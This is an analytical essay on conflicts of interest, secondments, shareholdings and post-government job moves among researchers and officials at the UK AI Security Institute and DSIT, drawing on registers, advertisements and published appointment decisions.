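DSIT's registers of interests cover board and committee members and direct ministerial appointees such as Hogarth and Clifford, but not the researchers who run the AI Security Institute's tests. Public information about those researchers comes from progress reports, job advertisements, lists of appointments and biographies. Most of the recruits whose terms are on record became temporary civil servants, and only a few were secondees.

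### Two-year appointments

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed one researcher who specialised in the most advanced AI models, Nitarshan Rajkumar. He had paused a PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI. Some had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft, and others at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. In its second progress report that autumn, the taskforce raised the total to 150 years. Neither total shows how many researchers had resigned from their old jobs and how many were on loan.

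The Civil Service Commission's list of senior or highly paid people who joined under class approvals between April and September 2025 names 15 recruits to the institute, all on 24-month temporary appointments. They include the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer and several engineers. The list omits people whose names the government keeps confidential, and it does not give anyone's previous employer.

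In reply to an information request, DSIT listed 15 people it had appointed by exception between 4 July and 19 August 2024. Five were technical staff at the institute, and four of those were three grades below the Senior Civil Service. The only person marked as a secondee was a policy manager for AI. DSIT withheld the names of everyone below the Senior Civil Service as personal data. The request had not asked for the policy manager's home employer, and DSIT did not give it.

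Two weeks earlier DSIT had told another requester that its work involved "significant numbers of secondees and fixed term technical hires". DSIT gave the institute's short-term technical staff as its example, so the remark does not show that the institute had many secondees. The Civil Service Commission's October 2025 list shows two secondees at DSIT, an investment strategy lead and a local government secondee, and neither title suggests work on testing AI models.

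A temporary appointment gives the department more control than a secondment, but it does not remove the industry's influence. Someone on a 24-month contract has to think about their next job from early on, and the most likely employers include the companies whose models they test. They may have several potential employers to please, whereas a secondee has one. They cannot declare a job that nobody has offered yet, so the protection has to come from the exit rules.

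### People who left AI companies

Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving left AI companies for jobs at the institute. Leung left OpenAI in 2023 to become chief technology officer, as Markson reported. Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and then DeepMind before he became chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he described the post as his first job in government after ten years in AI.

Both joined before the 2024 update to the guidance, so they had to declare their interests when they started work, not before the job offer. If Leung reported to the taskforce's first director, Ollie Ilott, he would have made the decision on her interests. Ilott had come from the Prime Minister's private office. As a career official, he could judge whether a shareholding was acceptable, but he might have needed a researcher's help to judge how somebody could make a test easier without anyone noticing.

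The AI Security Institute's website cites its leaders' past work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as evidence of their expertise, but it does not say whether any of them still hold shares in those companies. The guidance did not require DSIT to publish that information, so its absence does not show that anyone failed to declare a shareholding or that a manager failed to deal with one.

Leung's case also shows that disclosure depends on the type of appointment. In August 2025 she took over from Clifford as the Prime Minister's AI adviser and split her time between Number 10 and the institute. DSIT had published Clifford's interests because he was a direct ministerial appointee. If Leung did the job as a civil servant, DSIT had to publish only her paid outside jobs, even though she helped to lead the institute, which tests the companies' models.

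When the Cabinet Office announced Leung as the institute's vice-chair, it disclosed that she would also be security adviser to the AI Taskforce and a part-time visiting fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. It mentioned no other interests and no limits on her work. DSIT had taken 11 months to publish Clifford's interests as a member of the advisory board. If the vice-chair's post is a direct ministerial appointment, the Cabinet Office should publish a register of her interests too.

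Irving may also have had an outside role. *Geoffrey Irving*, a profile on the website of Yoshua Bengio's AI safety nonprofit LawZero, lists him as chief scientist of the government institute, but the institute now calls him its former chief scientist. Either he had some connection with LawZero while he worked for the government, or the profile is out of date. He would have had to declare any such role, but DSIT would have had to publish it only if it was paid and he was a member of the Senior Civil Service. Bengio, a computer scientist, also sits on the institute's advisory board, so a manager should have considered that link too.

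### Researchers from universities

Yarin Gal became the taskforce's research director in September 2023 and kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford. The taskforce announced both roles but did not state how many days he would work, who would pay him or what kind of contract he had. He could have been a part-time civil servant with an outside job, a secondee from Oxford or a contractor. He would have answered to DSIT for any breach of the Civil Service Code if he was a civil servant, but normally to Oxford if he was a secondee.

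The institute's website is vaguer about Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who also became a research director. It credits him and Irving with having "collectively led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford". This does not show who led which team or whether Oxford still employs Summerfield.

David Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, had a looser arrangement, working with the taskforce on the scope of its research programme before the AI Safety Summit. The progress report doesn't describe his terms either. Helping to set the programme's scope could have given him influence over later projects.

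Academics can have a financial interest even if they own no shares in an AI company, because the AI Security Institute also funds research. Its Alignment Project has made awards to more than 60 teams, according to the institute's *Chief Research Officer* advertisement of June 2026. A research director with a university post should therefore stay out of funding decisions that could benefit that university, as EPSRC's senior secondees do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise the institute not to become a research funder because this could overstretch its technical staff. Conflicts of interest are another reason for caution, since many of the people best able to judge applications work for possible applicants.

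### Secondees from nonprofits

The first progress report describes only two people, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, as secondees. They were co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways to govern new technologies, and joined "on secondment" to help create tests of the social effects of advanced AI models. The report doesn't give the length of the secondments or state whether DSIT reimbursed their salaries.

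DSIT should have had a signed agreement with the nonprofit, declarations from both women and a manager's decision on any conflicts. These documents would not normally be public. The taskforce promised that all its appointments would follow DSIT's conflicts policy and that the "standard business appointment rules" would apply when the appointments ended. If that promise covered secondees, it went further than the Rules, whose wording does not fit returning secondees well.

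Huang is now a research scientist on Anthropic's societal impacts team and still advises the nonprofit, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Saffron Huang* profile. Her government work and her present job are closely related, which is unsurprising for a researcher. Whether she needed permission depends on how soon she joined Anthropic, what she had seen in government and whether DSIT applied the Rules to its secondees. DSIT does not publish its decisions on junior staff, so the lack of a published decision does not show whether she applied or should have.

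In 2024, DSIT's *UX Engineer* advertisement offered a post at the AI Safety Institute for 12 to 24 months at £85,000 to £115,000 a year, and listed secondment as one possible contract. The institute encouraged applicants who did not meet the civil service nationality rules to apply anyway, because it might be able to second them from their current employer or "a third party organisation".

That could work because the model secondment policy exempts secondees from the nationality rules. But it means a secondee may have little connection to their home employer. Suppose a researcher leaves an AI company, signs a contract with a university they have never worked for, and goes straight to the institute on secondment. The university would formally be the home employer, but the researcher would still have shares in the company and former colleagues there. A manager who asked only about the home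 employer would miss these more important ties.

The advertisement shows that the institute was open to this arrangement, but not that anyone used it. By November 2026, the AI Security Institute was telling technical applicants on its careers page that it could hire people of almost all nationalities and sponsor their visas. This should reduce the need for a third party, although the page still mentions secondments and consulting contracts.

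### The Tony Blair Institute and the official who came back

The secondments that have attracted the most criticism were in DSIT's AI policy work, not in model testing. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that the department had taken senior staff on secondment from the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consulting firm, and from the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation set up by Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison. Faculty, the AI company whose shares Hogarth and Clifford had sold, also placed an employee there.

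The Tony Blair Institute hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then seconded them back to DSIT to do the same job. One article called this arrangement a potential loophole in the rules that stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues.

The description is fair, because the Business Appointment Rules assume that a leaver will be outside government when contacting former colleagues. This official had a new employer but still worked among the same colleagues. By contrast, Liam Wilkinson, DSIT's head of AI incubation, left for the Tony Blair Institute in the spring of 2026. DSIT (2026) barred him for a year from lobbying the government for his new employer or using his contacts to give it an unfair advantage. The result is odd, because someone on secondment from the same employer would meet those contacts every day.

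Even a strict secondment agreement would not have removed the risk, because the official kept doing the same work while an organisation that tries to influence AI policy gained control over their career. A department could prevent this by refusing to take a former official back as a secondee until their restrictions under the Rules had ended. If it needed the person to continue, it could ask them to delay their resignation.

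### Contracted organisations

By late October 2023 the taskforce also had 11 outside partners, including Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The guidance on outside interests applies to civil servants, so a partner's staff would have had to declare their interests only if the contract required it.

Some partners already had ties to the companies whose models the taskforce wanted to test. ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing their models before release. Heidy Khlaaf, who led Trail of Bits' work for the taskforce, had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, at OpenAI. The taskforce published both facts as evidence of expertise.

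It was less clear about a link between one of its advisers and one of its partners. Paul Christiano, a member of its advisory board, had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where ARC Evals began, and had also run a team at OpenAI. The progress report mentions his board seat and the partnership with ARC Evals under separate headings, without connecting them or explaining whether he had any part in choosing partners. An advisory board may have no say in such choices. If so, the report could have stated this in one sentence.

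### No published rule on shares or former employers

DSIT wanted the institute to provide tests "independent of commercial pressures", according to the institute's founding paper. An individual researcher's independence depends partly on whether they are allowed to own shares in an AI company and to test a model that their former employer built.

The institute doesn't answer either question in its public documents. The taskforce referred only to DSIT's ordinary policy on conflicts. The careers page of November 2026 covers pay, pensions, parental leave, visas and security vetting, but not shareholdings or former employers. On the same page, the institute promises staff opportunities to "publish and collaborate externally", which could create new outside interests. The 2024 advertisement for an engineer covers childcare vouchers and a database of people dismissed for fraud, but not shares.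 In its advertisement for a chief research officer, the institute asks for the "independence required of a public institution" but doesn't define it.

The institute may well have an internal rule, or its managers may handle each case carefully under the central guidance. Public documents do not show whether either is true. But an unpublished rule does not help an applicant who, like the researcher in the earlier hypothetical case, may have to decide whether to give up unvested shares. The institute could publish such a rule without revealing anything about any company's model.

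The institute could also add a short statement to each test report, for example that nobody who ran the test had worked for the developer in the previous two years or owned its shares. Readers would learn more from this than from a general promise of independence. The institute would not have to name junior researchers, so it would avoid the main privacy objection to publishing their declarations. If the only suitable expert had a tie to the developer, the institute could explain in the statement what that person did and who checked the work.

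### Departures to AI companies

DSIT's published decisions for 2025 include two moves to Anthropic and one to NScale, which builds data centres for AI. These moves and Wilkinson's the following spring show reasonably well what conditions DSIT imposes on people who leave AI jobs.

| Official | Last government job | New job | Time between jobs | Limits on contact with government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
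| Daisy McGregor | Deputy director, AI international policy | External affairs, Anthropic | 18 days | None for three months, then no lobbying until a year after leaving, with exceptions |
| Imran Shafi | Director, AI opportunities and policy | Chief strategy officer, NScale | Start date not settled | No lobbying for a year |
| James Lowe | Head of AI engineering | Member of technical staff, Anthropic | 1 day | None |
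| Liam Wilkinson | Head of AI incubation | Principal applied AI engineer, Tony Blair Institute | 13 days | No lobbying for a year |

DSIT told all four to stay out of commercial discussions involving their future employer while still in government, and not to use privileged information afterwards. It also immediately removed McGregor and Shafi from live policy discussions. None of the four had to wait a fixed period before starting their new jobs.

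The conditions for Lowe and Wilkinson are hard to reconcile. Both moved from one technical job to another, but DSIT banned only Wilkinson from lobbying. It may have thought that an engineer at Anthropic was unlikely to lobby, or that the Tony Blair Institute's business made lobbying more likely. The published decisions don't include reasons, so it is unclear whether DSIT judged the risks to be different or was inconsistent.

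McGregor's conditions were the strictest of the four, but they contained a large exception. In February 2025, the month she left, the government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on using AI in public services. DSIT led the work, according to ACOBA's *Advice letter* to Liam Booth-Smith, a former special adviser who also joined the company. DSIT allowed McGregor to work on "all aspects" of the memorandum for Anthropic, including ideas for further collaboration. The three-month ban on contact would have delayed this work, but the lobbying ban did not prevent it.

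The exception is defensible because both sides had agreed to work together and the government could benefit from dealing with someone who understood how it operated. But a company would most want a former official's help with future collaboration, and developing an idea with the government is hard to distinguish from asking it for business. The decision does not record whether McGregor had worked on the memorandum as an official, which would be the most useful fact for judging the exception.

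No entry in DSIT's lists for 2025 and the first three months of 2026 identifies an applicant as technical staff from the AI Security Institute. Researchers may still have left for companies, because the lists leave out staff below SCS1 or an equivalent level. A well-paid engineer can be named on the Commission's list when they join, because that list uses salary as well as grade, but can leave without any public record if DSIT does not treat their post as equivalent to the Senior Civil Service. Now that the institute is part of the Cabinet Office, decisions on its senior leavers should appear in that department's lists.

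Other departures are only partly documented. The careers page lists both Irving and Gal as former leaders of the institute but does not give their next jobs. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024. As far as his later biography shows, he did not go straight back to industry. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* profile describes him as a visiting fellow there and a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. His experience in government therefore helped to shape rules for AI companies, which is not what people usually mean by a revolving door.

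### The charge of capture

Khlaaf, who had worked with the taskforce as a contractor in 2023, criticised the institute in February 2025, when it changed its name and announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She was then chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the technology industry. She argued that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships" and warned that superficial checks could give AI systems "a clean chit before they are ready".

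She objects to the institute's relations with companies, which rules on personal interests do not cover. The institute's website describes "close collaborations with AI companies" that give it privileged access to how they develop models and let it support their safety decisions. The chief research officer is expected to build trust with the companies while remaining independent of them.

openDemocracy's article on secondments made a different charge, that the government was having its AI policy "outsourced". This is a stronger criticism of DSIT's policy teams than of the institute, since it concerns organisations that placed their own employees in the department. A secondee who drafts policy can affect an entire market, whereas a researcher who tests a model produces results that colleagues can check. Still, the presence of secondees does not show what they changed. To establish influence,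 a critic would need evidence such as a draft that a secondee rewrote to suit the home employer, or advice that officials dropped after the employer objected.

Staff from research nonprofits can also bring bias into government, even when no company gains from it. The taskforce recruited from or worked with Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, which all worked on severe risks from advanced AI. Researchers from a small field can bring shared assumptions with them and, if a few donors fund much of that field, may bring those donors' priorities too. The guidance's list of interests does not specifically mention donors to a secondee's home employer, so a manager should ask about them.

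The taskforce's early work supports this theory only modestly. Its first evaluation priorities included losing control of AI systems, a central concern of those nonprofits. But they also included bias, privacy and effects on democracy, and the taskforce brought in Siddarth, Huang and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms, to work on these. In 2025 ministers moved the institute's focus towards security while Leung and Irving were still among its leaders, which suggests ministers had at least as much say over its direction as the researchers.

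The institute's defenders reply that the government cannot test advanced models without people who have worked on them. In its first progress report, the taskforce quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as saying of AI that there was "no one in the government who could get it right". It argued that, without a neutral tester, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field where the civil service struggles to recruit. The AI Safety Institute's 2026 job advertisement, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, describes a staff that combines experienced civil servants with researchers "who would typically work at frontier AI labs".

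Irving, a researcher, thought coordination on AI was important and under-resourced, and urged other technical people to consider working in government. Leung told the Civil Service Commission that the special recruitment process had allowed the institute to compete for "globally sought-after talent". Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, said it had achieved this "not by lowering standards".

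The institute's test results give the defence some support. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before their release, and a captured tester would have less reason to look so hard. But companies usually want to hear about weaknesses privately so they can fix them. These findings therefore don't show how the institute would behave if a company wanted it to keep quiet. A better test would be whether it published a serious finding against the wishes of a company it depended on for access.

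A person's background is poor evidence on its own of how they will treat AI companies. Khlaaf worked at OpenAI and became a critic of industry partnerships, while an official who has never worked for a company may be too trusting of one. The need for expertise justifies hiring people from AI companies, but not letting them test their former employers' models without safeguards. Such conflicts were harder to avoid in June 2023, when DSIT had a single specialist. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff and should usually be able to find somebody else to run the test.
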